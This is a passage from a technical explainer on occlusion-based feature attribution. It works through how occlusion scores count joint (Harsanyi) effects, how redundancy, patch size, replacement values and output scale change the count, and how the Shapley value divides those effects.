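An analyst who has the scores and the total effect can learn something about the groups without computing any d(S). Dividing the sum of the scores by the total effect gives

Σ |S| d(S) / Σ d(S).

If no d(S) is negative, this ratio is the average group size, weighted by how much each group contributes. In the study room it is 9/5, or 1.8, because 3 points come from one object alone and 2 come from a group of three. In the Boolean example it is 2.

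The cancer patient from the QCancer example has a much higher ratio. Her body mass index had a negative score, so for simplicity we keep that variable at her own value and consider the other five. Their scores add up to 110.6 percentage points. Their total effect cannot exceed her whole risk of 31.9 points, so the ratio is at least 3.46. If none of the effects among the five is negative, some of her predicted risk must come from groups of four or five variables. None would be negative, for instance, in a model that starts from a small base risk and multiplies it by a factor greater than 1 for each risk factor. Multiplication gives every group of risk factors in such a model a joint effect, even if the formula has no explicit interaction term.

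If some groups have negative joint effects, the ratio is no longer an average and can be large even when no group has more than two members. An excess of zero also doesn't prove that the model is additive, because a positive joint effect in one pair can cancel an equally large negative one in another.

Comparing a variable's occlusion score with its independent effect gives more specific information, because the difference between them is the sum of all the joint effects that involve the variable:

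a_i − d({i}) = Σ d(S), over all S that contain i and at least one other variable.

Fumagalli and colleagues computed both quantities for a language model that rates the sentiment of film reviews from −1 to 1. The model gave the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" a score of 0.81, compared with 0.54 when every word was missing. The word "but" had a negative independent effect, yet its occlusion score was positive. The joint effects involving "but" must therefore be positive in total and outweigh its independent effect.

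This makes sense linguistically, because "but" by itself is a mildly bad sign in a review, and in this sentence it cancels a complaint. A separate calculation of pairwise interactions also found strong positive values for "bad" with "but" and for "but" with "enjoyable". An occlusion chart of the sentence would show a single positive bar for "but", which hides the word's own negative effect.

### The same result from a Taylor series

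Deng and colleagues derived the formula in another way, as part of a comparison of fourteen attribution methods. Some of those methods use gradients, so the researchers needed a description of the model that gradients could share with occlusion. They chose the Taylor series, which writes a smooth function as its value at a baseline point b plus an infinite sum of simpler terms. Each term is a constant, which comes from the derivatives of f at b, multiplied by powers of the distances between the input and the baseline. One such term might be

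c × (x1 − b1)² × (x2 − b2) × (x3 − b3)².

Setting x1, x2 or x3 to its baseline value makes one factor zero, so the whole term vanishes. Each Taylor term therefore behaves like one of the switches described earlier, and it belongs to the group of variables that appear in it, whatever their powers. For example, the term above and c × (x1 − b1)(x2 − b2)(x3 − b3) both belong to {1, 2, 3}.

d(S) is the sum of all the terms that involve exactly the variables in S. Deng and colleagues prove this by showing that these sums reproduce the output v(T) for every selection T. Only the Harsanyi dividends can do that, so the sums must equal them. Terms in one variable, whatever their powers, combine into its independent effect. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld give the example of a polynomial with terms in x1, x1² and x1x2 and a baseline of zero. The x1 and x1² terms together make up the independent effect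 of x1, and only the x1x2 term is a joint effect.

Theorem 3 in the work of Deng and colleagues applies this to single-variable occlusion. Replacing i with its baseline value has one of two consequences for each term. Terms that contain i vanish, whether i appears alone or with other variables, and terms without i stay exactly as they were. The score of i is therefore the sum of all the terms that contain i:

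a_i = (all terms in i alone) + (all terms in i together with other variables).

Each term has a weight of 1, so a term of size I that involves |S| variables appears in |S| scores and adds |S| × I to their sum. Deng and colleagues write that occlusion "repeatedly allocates" the interaction effect to each variable in the group.

Theorem 5 extends the result to prediction difference. For each sampled replacement value, Theorem 3 gives the score as a sum of effects, and the prediction difference is the average of those sums. Theorem 5 assumes that all variables share the same replacement value in each sample. This assumption is unnatural for a table with columns such as age and income, but it doesn't affect the formula for a_i. Scoring variable i replaces only that variable, so the baseline values of the other variables can change the individual effects but not their sum.

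The Taylor approach applies to fewer models than inclusion and exclusion. It works only if the series reproduces the model, which rules out decision trees, logical rules and networks built from ReLU units. Such networks are very common, but their outputs have corners where no derivative exists. Deng and colleagues suggest that a smooth approximation can still give insight into them. Occlusion does not need this approximation, because the subtraction above holds whether or not the series is valid. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that when the series is valid, the grouped Taylor terms equal the effects from inclusion and exclusion. The individual terms are useful for methods such as integrated gradients, which divides each term according to the powers in it.

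Deng and colleagues also tested the theorems numerically on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. They trained a second-order polynomial, in which each term contained at most two variables, and a three-layer neural network with sigmoid units, which are smooth. They then compared the actual attribution scores with those predicted from the Taylor terms using the theorems. Because a Taylor expansion can have infinitely many terms, they used only those of the first and second order. The error was the size of the difference, as a percentage of the size of the actual scores, averaged over inputs.

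| Method | Error, polynomial | Error, sigmoid network |
|---|---|---|
| Single-variable occlusion | 0 | 2.46% |
| Prediction difference | 0 | 2.69% |

The polynomial's errors must be zero because it has no terms above the second order to leave out. The network's errors of about 2.5% come from stopping the series at the second order. They don't count against the theorems, which are exact when the series includes every term.

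Pairs of pixels may account for a smaller share of an ordinary occlusion map than they do here, because Deng and colleagues made their baseline by adding random noise to the input. If the noise is small, the replacement values lie close to the original ones, and multiplying several small distances together gives a very small number. A grey or black replacement can be much further from the original value, so terms in three or more variables can contribute more.

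In the same test on the sigmoid network, the Shapley value had an error of 1.18%, less than half that of occlusion. Repeated crediting may be part of the reason. When the calculation leaves out a joint effect among three pixels, each pixel's occlusion score loses the whole effect, but its Shapley value loses only a third of it.

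## What happens when variables duplicate one another?

A variable's occlusion score includes every joint effect that the variable takes part in. When a joint effect is negative, occlusion deducts it from the score of every variable involved. If several variables duplicate one another, these repeated deductions can cancel everything they contributed, so the parts of the input that determine the output may all score zero.

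### Two variables, either of which is enough

Let f = x1 OR x2, which is 1 if at least one input is 1. The input is (1, 1) and the replacement value is zero, as in the product model. The table compares the two models.

| Quantity | f = x1x2 | f = x1 OR x2 |
|---|---|---|
| v({1}), v({2}) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| v({1, 2}) | 1 | 1 |
| Independent effects d({1}), d({2}) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Joint effect d({1, 2}) | 1 | −1 |
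| Occlusion scores a_1, a_2 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Sum of the scores | 2 | 0 |
| Total effect | 1 | 1 |

In the OR model, either variable alone raises the output from 0 to 1. Their independent effects add up to 2, but both together raise the output by only 1, so the joint effect is −1. The total effect includes this correction for overlap once. Occlusion includes the full −1 in each variable's score, so each score is 1 − 1 = 0. The scores add up to 0 while the total effect is 1, an excess of −1.

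More copies give the same result. In x1 OR x2 OR x3, each variable has an independent effect of 1, each pair has a joint effect of −1, and the group of three has a joint effect of +1. Every variable scores 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. The effects cancel for any number of copies, because removing one leaves at least one other and the output doesn't change.

### Masking one side of an OR

In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) use the OR model as the central example in an early criticism of removing one variable at a time. They criticize two methods from 2008, including the prediction difference, which Kononenko had helped to invent. They imagine asking someone who knows Boolean logic for the result of "1 OR 1", and then for the result of "something OR 1". The answer is 1 both times, so the first value seems irrelevant, and by symmetry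 so does the second. Removing one variable at a time therefore wrongly gives neither value any credit for the answer.

Each step is correct. With x2 in place, x1 makes no difference. The mistake is to infer that both variables are irrelevant because each is dispensable individually. Theories of causation face the same difficulty, called overdetermination. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) notes that in such cases something can count as a cause even though the outcome would have occurred without it.

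Štrumbelj and Kononenko average over the values 0 and 1 instead of replacing a variable with zero. With both values unknown, the OR is true three times out of four, so the total effect is 1/4. The independent effects are 1/4 each and the joint effect is −1/4. Averaging makes the effects smaller, but both occlusion scores are still zero. Their method uses every subset of variables and divides each joint effect equally among the variables involved, which gives the Shapley value.

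The same problem can arise in a trained model. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, used a standard test problem, Monks1, in which the class is 1 if the first two attributes are equal or the fifth attribute is 1. They explained a record that met both conditions. A neural network had learned both, so changing any single attribute left its prediction unchanged, and occluding one attribute at a time would have scored every attribute zero. A naive Bayes model could not represent the equality and relied on the fifth attribute alone. Removing that attribute would lower its prediction, so occlusion would detect the attribute's influence even though this model had learned only half the rule.

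The errors depend on whether the model can use one variable in place of another. The 2010 article attributes them to conditionally dependent values, but the inputs to an OR can be completely independent. A duplicated column in the data is redundant in the model only if the model uses both versions. In a second data set from the 2013 article, two of the five columns were exact copies of two others. The neural network used the originals and the copies, while an ensemble of decision trees used only one column from each pair and predicted equally well.

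*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers a team of language-model agents in which every agent has an identical clone. Removing one agent leaves its clone to do the job, so every agent scores zero. The researchers excluded such workflows from their main evaluation, partly because the zeros would reflect the scoring method more than the task.

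### What the method's inventors concede

Robnik-Šikonja, the first author of the 2008 article, accepts the criticism. He writes in his 2018 description of EXPLAIN that the method cannot detect "certain higher order dependencies (in particular disjunctions)" or redundancies, because it considers one variable at a time. The software documentation, *Explanation of Predictions for Classification and Regression Models*, also warns that EXPLAIN is fast but might miss explanations expressed redundantly in the model.

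Occlusion does respond to many interactions. Robnik-Šikonja's example is a parity rule, whose output depends on whether an odd number of three variables are 1. Changing any one of them flips the answer, so each scores 0.5. The scores add up to 1.5, but knowing all three values raises the probability of the right answer by only 0.5, from 0.5 to 1.

Both kinds of error can occur in a single model. The rule from the 2008 article, C = A1 and (A2 equals A3), has eight possible records. The table gives the scores for each, again with 0 and 1 equally likely for every missing value. The output being explained is the probability of the answer the rule gives for that record.

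| Records (A1, A2, A3) | Answer | Scores of A1, A2, A3 | Sum | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) | true | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 3/2 | 3/4 |
| (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) | false | 1/2, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) | false | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) | false | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

In the last row, the rule is false for two reasons: A1 is 0, and A2 and A3 differ. Correcting only one of these leaves the rule false, so at least two values have to change to change the answer, and occlusion changes only one. The effects are 1/4 for A1 alone, 1/4 for A2 with A3, and −1/4 for all three together. Each variable is in one positive effect and the negative one, which cancel out, so each scores zero.

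An all-zero chart can therefore mean either that the model ignored the input or that it had more evidence than it needed. For these two records, the total effect of 1/4 rules out the first explanation.

### Saturation

Variables can also duplicate one another partially. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate this with a small network whose output is equivalent to

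y = min(1, x1 + x2).

The output rises with the sum of the inputs until it reaches 1, where it stops. This levelling off is called saturation. At (1, 1), setting either input to zero changes nothing, exactly as in the OR model. Smaller inputs give intermediate cases:

| x1 and x2 | Total effect | Joint effect | Score of each | Sum of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
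| 0.6 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The model is additive and the scores are correct until the output reaches the ceiling. Beyond that point, stronger evidence lowers the scores, because when one input is removed, the other keeps the output closer to the ceiling. Shrikumar and colleagues conclude that removal-based methods may underestimate the importance of saturated features.

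Occlusion handles saturation in a single variable. If y = min(1, x1) and x1 = 5, a small change in x1 has no effect, so a slope-based method gives x1 zero credit. Replacing x1 with zero, however, lowers the output from 1 to 0. Occlusion fails only when the remaining variables keep the output near its maximum.

Variables can duplicate one another in photographs, where many regions may support the same class. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, took a picture of two zebras, removed either a zebra's head or part of a body, and ran the altered pictures through five classifiers. The largest fall in the probability of "zebra" was from 0.9805 to 0.9711, in DenseNet. In AlexNet and Inception V3, the probability stayed the same to four decimal places after every removal, and in DenseNet two of the removals slightly raised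 it. Filling the gaps with noise led to the same conclusion.

The saturation may come partly from converting raw class scores into probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. Gu and Tresp repeated the test on the raw scores and found that the saturation sometimes remained, including in Inception V3 and ResNet. One photograph is not enough to show how common the problem is. Small drops alone also don't prove redundancy, since a network that recognised zebras from the grassland would produce them too. Removing both animals at once would distinguish between the two explanations.

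Saturation can also reverse a ranking. For a photograph of a tiger, prediction difference marked the grass in the background as relevant. Gu and Tresp suggest that removing part of the tiger changed the prediction little because the rest remained, while the grass provided a little evidence found nowhere else in the image. If so, the map ranked regions by how hard they were to replace, which put the grass above the tiger even though it was a minor clue.

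One remedy is to keep each variable in turn, remove all the others and divide the resulting drop equally among those removed. A variable's score is the sum of its shares. For the model max(x1, x2, x3) at (1, 1, 0), ordinary prediction difference gives three zeros, while the remedy gives 1/2, 1/2 and 0. But this result depends on the irrelevant third variable. With only x1 and x2 in the model, keeping one is the same as removing the other, so the method reduces to occlusion and both scores are zero again.

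*Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) uses redundancy to test other attribution methods. The input contains two patches that contribute equally, and either one is enough to produce the exact output, so removing one at a time would credit neither. A good method should credit both. Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a region that preserves the prediction, tended to select only one. Guided Backpropagation credited both, but it also credited a patch with no effect on the output, so its result was not evidence that it had detected the redundancy.

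Individual pixels may also duplicate one another, though less obviously. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) compared single-pixel occlusion with integrated gradients on a handwritten zero. Integrated gradients, unlike occlusion, gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit. The researchers then deleted pixels in order of each method's scores, starting with the highest. Following the occlusion ranking lowered the output faster at first, but after about 20 deletions the integrated gradients ranking had the larger effect. Ancona and colleagues suggest that each central pixel matters little while its neighbours remain, but that deleting several together lowers the output. The results fit that explanation but do not prove it, because the two rankings also differ in other pixels.

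### Errors that cancel

An excess of zero can conceal positive and negative joint effects that cancel, as in the model

f = x1x2 + (x3 OR x4),

with all four inputs equal to 1 and zeros as replacements. The output is 2 and the total effect is also 2. Removing x1 or x2 lowers the output by 1, while removing x3 or x4 changes nothing. The scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which add up to 2.

Occlusion still miscounts every joint effect in this model. It assigns the product's +1 to both x1 and x2 and the OR's −1 to both x3 and x4, so the errors cancel and the excess is 1 − 1 = 0. The chart attributes the whole output to x1 and x2, although x3 and x4 together supply half of it.

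The model g = x1 + x2, which ignores x3 and x4 completely, has the same output, the same four scores and the same total effect. In the earlier comparison of two models with identical scores, one extra run on the empty input was enough to tell them apart. Here it is not. The difference appears only when several variables are missing at once:

| Variables removed | Sum of their scores | Actual drop in f | Actual drop in g |
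|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| x3 and x4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x1 and x3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x1, x2 and x3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| x1, x3 and x4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| All four | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A correct sum therefore does not show that joint effects are absent. Ancona and colleagues define a stricter standard, Sensitivity-n, which requires the scores for every set of n variables to add up to the change in output from removing that set. Occlusion meets it for n = 1 by definition. Completeness is the case where n includes all the variables, and occlusion meets that for f as well, but it fails at the sizes in between.

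Ancona and colleagues prove that occlusion and the four gradient-based methods they studied all meet the standard at every size only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. Occlusion alone can meet it even if the model is nonlinear in each variable, provided every joint effect is zero for the input and replacement values in use.

Testing variables in pairs is a practical start. Twenty columns form 190 pairs, so the check needs 190 more runs, and it would expose both errors in f. It would still miss a variable with two duplicates, because removing any two of the three copies leaves the output unchanged.

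## How do patches, replacement values and output scale change the count?

Removing pixels in patches changes how many times the scores count each joint effect. The replacement values and the output scale also matter. Depending on these three choices, an analyst can get a positive excess, a negative excess or none from the same model and input.

### What a patch's score contains

Replacing one variable turns off every joint effect that needs it. Replacing a patch P turns off every joint effect that needs at least one of its pixels, and leaves

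v(N without P) = v(∅) + Σ d(S), over all non-empty S with no pixel in P.

Subtracting this from v(N) gives the patch's score:

a_P = Σ d(S), over all S with at least one pixel in P.

Fumagalli and colleagues call this sum the full joint effect of the patch. It includes each d(S) once, no matter how many pixels of S lie inside P, because occluding the patch removes that effect only once.

Now suppose that the patches cover the image without overlapping, and let t(S) be the number of patches that contain at least one pixel of S. Each d(S) appears in t(S) scores, so

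sum of the patch scores = Σ t(S) d(S), and excess = Σ (t(S) − 1) d(S).

When occlusion removes whole patches, a joint effect is counted once for each patch it touches rather than once for each variable in the group. A joint effect that fits inside one patch is therefore counted only once and adds nothing to the excess.

For example, let four pixels in a 2 × 2 block have a joint effect of 12, with no other effects in the image.

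| Removed at a time | Patches touched | Score of each | Sum | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 4 | 12 | 48 | 36 |
| Two pixels, half the block | 2 | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| All four pixels | 1 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

The position of the grid can matter as much as the size of the patches. If 2 × 2 patches line up with the block, the sum is 12. Moving the grid one pixel sideways splits the block between two patches and raises the sum to 24. Moving it one pixel diagonally splits the block between four patches and raises the sum to 48, the same as removing single pixels.

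If no joint effect is negative, merging patches cannot raise the sum, because no group can span more patches after merging than before. With negative joint effects, merging can move the excess away from zero. The model x1x2 + (x3 OR x4) had no excess because its two errors cancelled. Merging x1 and x2 corrects the first error but leaves the second, so the scores become 1, 0 and 0 against a total effect of 2. Merging x3 and x4 as well gives the correct scores of 1 and 1.

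A single patch that covers the whole image always has an excess of zero, because its score is the total effect. However, that score contains no information about where in the image the effect comes from.

### Painting a patch's score onto its pixels

A heatmap usually shows every pixel in a patch in the same colour. Deng and colleagues show in their Theorem 4 that this colour represents the independent effects of all the pixels in the patch, plus every joint effect that involves at least one of them. A pixel can therefore be credited with a joint effect in which it plays no part, which Deng and colleagues regard as a mistake.

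If a 3 × 3 patch covers the four-pixel block, the map gives all nine pixels a value of 12, even though the model ignores five of them, and the pixel values add up to 108. Dividing the score by nine before colouring the patch brings the sum back to 12, but the five irrelevant pixels still receive more than half of it. The original score of 12 is correct for the patch as a whole, and the error arises only when someone reads it as the score of each pixel.

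Overlapping windows also count even independent effects more than once. Zintgraf and colleagues average the scores of overlapping 10 × 10 windows. Every pixel away from the edges lies in 100 windows, so the window scores include its independent effect 100 times. Averaging does not remove this repetition, because it splits each window's score equally among its 100 pixels, and the pixel values still add up to the sum of the window scores.

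Dividing the whole map by 100 makes each independent effect count once. The number of times a joint effect counts then depends on how far apart its pixels are. A 2 × 2 block touches 11 × 11 = 121 windows, so with fixed replacements its joint effect of 12 adds about 14.5 to the map. If the four pixels are at least ten pixels apart, no window contains two of them, so they touch 400 windows and the same joint effect adds 48. Overlapping windows therefore nearly eliminate repeated crediting for fine local patterns, but not for combinations of distant parts, such as an animal's ears and tail.

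Some implementations add overlapping scores instead of averaging them. The algorithm in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) adds each mask's relative drop in the output to every pixel under the mask, then rescales the map so that it sums to 1. With a sliding window, adding the scores gives pixels near the edge less credit simply because fewer windows cover them.

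### Choosing the size of the patch

Researchers have mostly chosen patch sizes by how the maps look. Selvaraju and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compared six sizes from 10 × 10 to 90 × 90 pixels on a photograph of a cat and judged 35 × 35 a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness. Zintgraf and colleagues preferred 10 × 10 for the same reason. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a picture with grey squares of different sizes and found that the map concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large. For networks that analyse faces, *Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that larger patches made the maps fuzzier without changing the general pattern.

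A smooth map is easier to read, but not necessarily more accurate. Zintgraf and colleagues also noticed that their maps for different window sizes were not simple averages of one another. Joint effects could explain this. In an additive model with fixed replacements, a window's score is the sum of its pixels' scores, so a map made with large windows would be a blurred version of the single-pixel map.

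Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, tested the effect of patch size more systematically. They placed a tennis ball on a black background 224 pixels wide and covered it with patches from 5 to 53 pixels wide. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of up to 29 pixels produced blank maps because of the redundancy problem: covering a small part of the ball hardly changed the classification. When the ball was only 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the patch and became larger than the ball, because a larger patch touches the ball from more positions. Along each axis, a 5-pixel patch touches it from 23 positions and a 53-pixel patch from 71.

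Bansal and colleagues then used 1,735 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers. On average, changing the patch size within the same range altered the occlusion maps more than changing the settings of two other attribution methods altered their maps. Changing a 53-pixel patch by one pixel left the maps almost identical. Even so, for the two standard classifiers, the maps' accuracy at locating the object varied by about 10% of its average. A small difference between two methods on such a test may therefore reflect the patch size.

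The same compromise arises with time series. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) describes a classifier that detects depression from electrical activity in the brain. The researchers removed 50 time steps at once, reasoning that much longer windows would hide local patterns, while much shorter ones would barely disturb a pattern that extends over time.

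### The replacement decides which effects are joint

With replacement values of (0, 0), the product model f = x1x2 at (1, 1) has scores of 1 and 1 and an excess of 1. If the replacement values are (1, 0), replacing x1 changes nothing, because its value stays at 1. Replacing x2 still lowers the output to 0. The scores are 0 and 1 and the total effect is 1, so there is no excess.

Fumagalli and colleagues give the general formula for the joint effect of a product. With replacement values b1 and b2,

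d({1, 2}) = (x1 − b1)(x2 − b2).

With two variables this is also the excess, so the analyst can make it positive, negative or zero without touching the model or the input:

| Replacement (b1, b2) | Scores of x1, x2 | Sum | Total effect | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (½, ½) | ½, ½ | 1 | ¾ | ¼ |
| (1, 0) | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | −1, 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | 2, 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

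With replacement values (1, 0), the whole output becomes an independent effect of x2, because x1 keeps its value of 1 even when the method counts it as missing. Similarly, if a black square covers part of an image that is already black, that part scores zero, even if the model relies on it being black.

In the last row, the model gives the same output for the input and the baseline, because the product of −1 and −1 is also 1. The total effect is therefore zero, yet each variable has a score of 2.

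### When the other variables can fill the gap

Inferring a missing value from the remaining variables can create joint effects even in a model that only adds its inputs. Let f = x1 + x2, where each variable is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the two always match. The output at (1, 1) is 2 and the average output is 1, so the total effect is 1.

If the method draws x1 from its overall frequencies, removing x1 lowers the average output to 1.5. Each variable then scores 0.5, and the scores add up correctly. If the method takes the match into account, x2 = 1 implies that x1 is also 1, so removing x1 changes nothing. Both variables then score zero. The independent effects are now 1 each and the joint effect is −1, as in the OR model.

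Fumagalli and colleagues tested this with four normally distributed variables, a correlation of up to 0.9 between every two of them, and the function

F = 2x1 + 2x2 + 2x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3.

The researchers explained the input (1, 1, 1, 1). With zeros as replacements, the occlusion scores from this formula are 4, 4, 3 and 0 at any correlation, which add up to 11, compared with a total effect of 8. With conditional replacements and a correlation of 0.9, they found that the scores became small because the other three variables supplied nearly everything the missing one had contributed. Calculating the averages exactly gives scores of about 0.14, 0.14, 0.11 and 0, which add up to 0.39, while the total effect is 7.1, so the excess falls from 3 to −6.7.

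The same arithmetic explains why Zintgraf and colleagues' conditional maps give little credit to pixels that their neighbours predict. The pixels they call redundant are redundant in the photographs, but not necessarily to the network. For example, if f = x1 in the earlier case of two matching variables, x1 alone determines the output, but conditional sampling still gives it a score of zero.

### Inputs the model has never seen

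Plausible replacements avoid a different problem. When a grey square covers part of an image, the model may respond to the square itself as well as to the loss of what it covers. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) mentions such artefacts and the proposal to fill the gap with realistic content from a generative model.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a classifier that correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan. When the researchers blacked out areas away from the tumour, the classifier's output changed to "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible. Removing those areas as one patch would therefore give them a positive score as evidence of a tumour. The formula for a_P would remain exact, but some of the effects in it would be artefacts of the black squares.

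Sridhar and colleagues report that the bias depends strongly on how much of the input is missing. Scoring one part removes little of the input, while measuring the total effect removes all of it. So the bias could distort the total effect, and therefore the excess, more than it distorts any single score.

Sridhar and colleagues compared how often a model predicted each class with and without masking, across eight medical datasets of images, text and tables. Changing the replacement value, for example to the average colour, did not reliably help. A linear correction to the model's outputs, trained to recover the prediction for the unmasked input, often worked better than retraining the whole model on masked inputs. The correction also improved SHAP and LIME explanations of the brain-scan classifier, but the researchers did not test occlusion. Scores computed with the correction describe the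 corrected model, which may differ from the model in use.

Some models can work without replacement values. A vision transformer processes an image as separate patches, called tokens, and can leave some out. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) argues that this avoids the bias, whereas a convolutional network needs a value for every pixel. However, Sridhar and colleagues found that their correction often outperformed a transformer they had modified to ignore masked patches. They also found that XGBoost, a widely used tree-based model that accepts missing values, showed more bias on two datasets when they used this capability.

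*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) reports that common classifiers for images and tables were badly calibrated on the altered inputs that explanation methods use. Among predictions that a well-calibrated classifier makes with 70% confidence, about 70% are correct. To improve calibration, Decker and colleagues divide the raw class scores by a number, called a temperature, that depends on the fraction of the input that is missing. This keeps the classes in the same order but changes the probabilities, so it can change the joint effects computed from them.

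In their experiments, the adjustment made explanations more stable and better at identifying the variables that matter for accuracy. Their theoretical guarantee for individual explanations is much weaker. It limits the average squared error in the scores to twice the worst calibration error plus √(8 log(1/δ)), where δ is the chance that the limit fails. For a 5% chance, the second term alone is about 4.9. Scores that are differences between probabilities lie between −1 and 1, so their squared error cannot exceed 4, which is already below that limit.

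### Sums on one scale are products on another

The output scale can create or remove an excess. For f = x1x2 at (2, 3), with 1 as the replacement for both variables, the output is 6 and the baseline output is 1, so the total effect is 5. Replacing x1 lowers the output to 3, which gives x1 a score of 3. Replacing x2 lowers it to 2, which gives x2 a score of 4. The scores add up to 7, which exceeds the total effect by 2.

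On a logarithmic scale, multiplication becomes addition:

| Quantity | Output | Natural log of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Score of x1 | 6 − 3 = 3 | log 6 − log 3 = 0.69 |
| Score of x2 | 6 − 2 = 4 | log 6 − log 2 = 1.10 |
| Sum of the scores | 7 | 1.79 |
| Total effect | 5 | 1.79 |
| Excess | 2 | 0 |

The log scores are log 2 and log 3, which means that x1 doubles the output and x2 triples it. Together, these effects account for the sixfold increase.

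Taking the logarithm of the output can also create a joint effect. For f = x1 + x2 at (2, 2), again with 1 as the replacement, the scores without the logarithm are 1 and 1, which sum to the total effect of 2. With a base-2 logarithm, each score is about 0.415 and the total effect is 1. The scores then sum to about 0.83, so the excess is about −0.17.

The choice between probabilities and log-odds also changes the count for classifiers. Consider two logistic regressions in which each of two variables adds 2 to the log-odds (in natural logarithms), so neither model has a joint effect on that scale. If the log-odds start at −4 with both variables missing, the probability is 0.018 with neither variable, 0.119 with one and 0.5 with both. Each variable's score is the drop from 0.5 to 0.119, or 0.381, and the two scores sum to 0.762, which is more than the total effect of 0.482. If the log-odds start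 at 0, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.881 and 0.982. Each score is then 0.101, and the sum of 0.202 is less than the same total effect. On the probability scale, the variables appear to reinforce each other in the first model and to be redundant in the second, even though their weights are the same in both.

Changing the output scale doesn't always remove the excess. In the product model with inputs of 1 and replacements of 0, the output is 1 when both variables are present and 0 otherwise. Any rescaling that keeps those two outputs distinct gives each variable a score equal to the total effect, so the scores sum to twice the total. In the OR model, both variables likewise score zero on every scale.

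The cancer patient's chart may be closer to the model that a logarithm can fix. Her six scores added up to at least 76.5 percentage points more than the total effect. If QCancer simply multiplied her risk factors, the scores would add up correctly on a log scale, and the chart's risks would imply a risk of about 0.01% for the healthy woman. Running the algorithm once on the healthy woman would test this.

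Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. An excess also depends on assumptions. The figure of 76.5 points, for example, applies to QCancer when six variables are removed separately, the baseline is a healthy 40-year-old woman and risk is measured in percentage points.

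## How does the Shapley value divide the same joint effects?

Occlusion gives each unit the whole of every joint effect it belongs to, regardless of the patches, replacement values or output scale. Those choices affect the size of the joint effects or which units take part in them. The Shapley value uses the same outputs v(S) but splits each joint effect equally among the units involved. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players earns together.

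### Averaging over every order

If an analyst removes variables one after another without putting them back, the changes in output add up to the total effect, but each variable's score depends on the order. The Shapley value averages over all the orders. Researchers usually describe it as adding variables instead of removing them:

1. Put the variables in some order.
2. Start from the empty input and restore the original values one at a time in that order.
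3. Record how much the output changes when each variable arrives.
4. Repeat this for every possible order and average each variable's changes.

The study-room classifier, f = 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book, has three variables and therefore six orders:

| Order of arrival | Book | Desk | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| book, desk, lamp | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| book, lamp, desk | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| desk, book, lamp | 3 | 0 | 2 |
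| lamp, book, desk | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| desk, lamp, book | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| lamp, desk, book | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 11/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Each row adds up to the total effect of 5, so the averages also add up to 5. The occlusion scores were 5, 2 and 2, which add up to 9.

In every order, the joint effect of 2 goes to the object that arrives last, because the effect needs all three. Each object is last in two of the six orders and so receives a third of the effect on average. The same reasoning works for any group S in any model. Its joint effect enters the output when its last member arrives, and each member is equally likely to be that one. The Shapley value of variable i, written φ_i, is therefore

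φ_i = Σ d(S) / |S|, over all S that contain i.

The occlusion score a_i is the same sum without the division by |S|. Occlusion scores every variable as if it were added last, but only one variable can be last in any given order.

Many orders lead to the same comparison. The change when i arrives depends on which variables came before it, but not on how they were arranged. Grouping the orders accordingly gives the usual formula:

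φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], over all S that do not contain i.

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the variables in S come before i. With three variables, it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each S with one member, and 1/3 when S contains both other variables. For the book, the weighted sum is 3/3 + 3/6 + 3/6 + 5/3 = 11/3, as before.

The subsets of a given size have a combined weight of 1/n. Only one subset contains every variable except i, and adding i to it changes the output by the occlusion score. In a table with twenty columns, a column's occlusion score therefore has a weight of one twentieth in the average that gives its Shapley value.

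### Occlusion satisfies three of the four axioms

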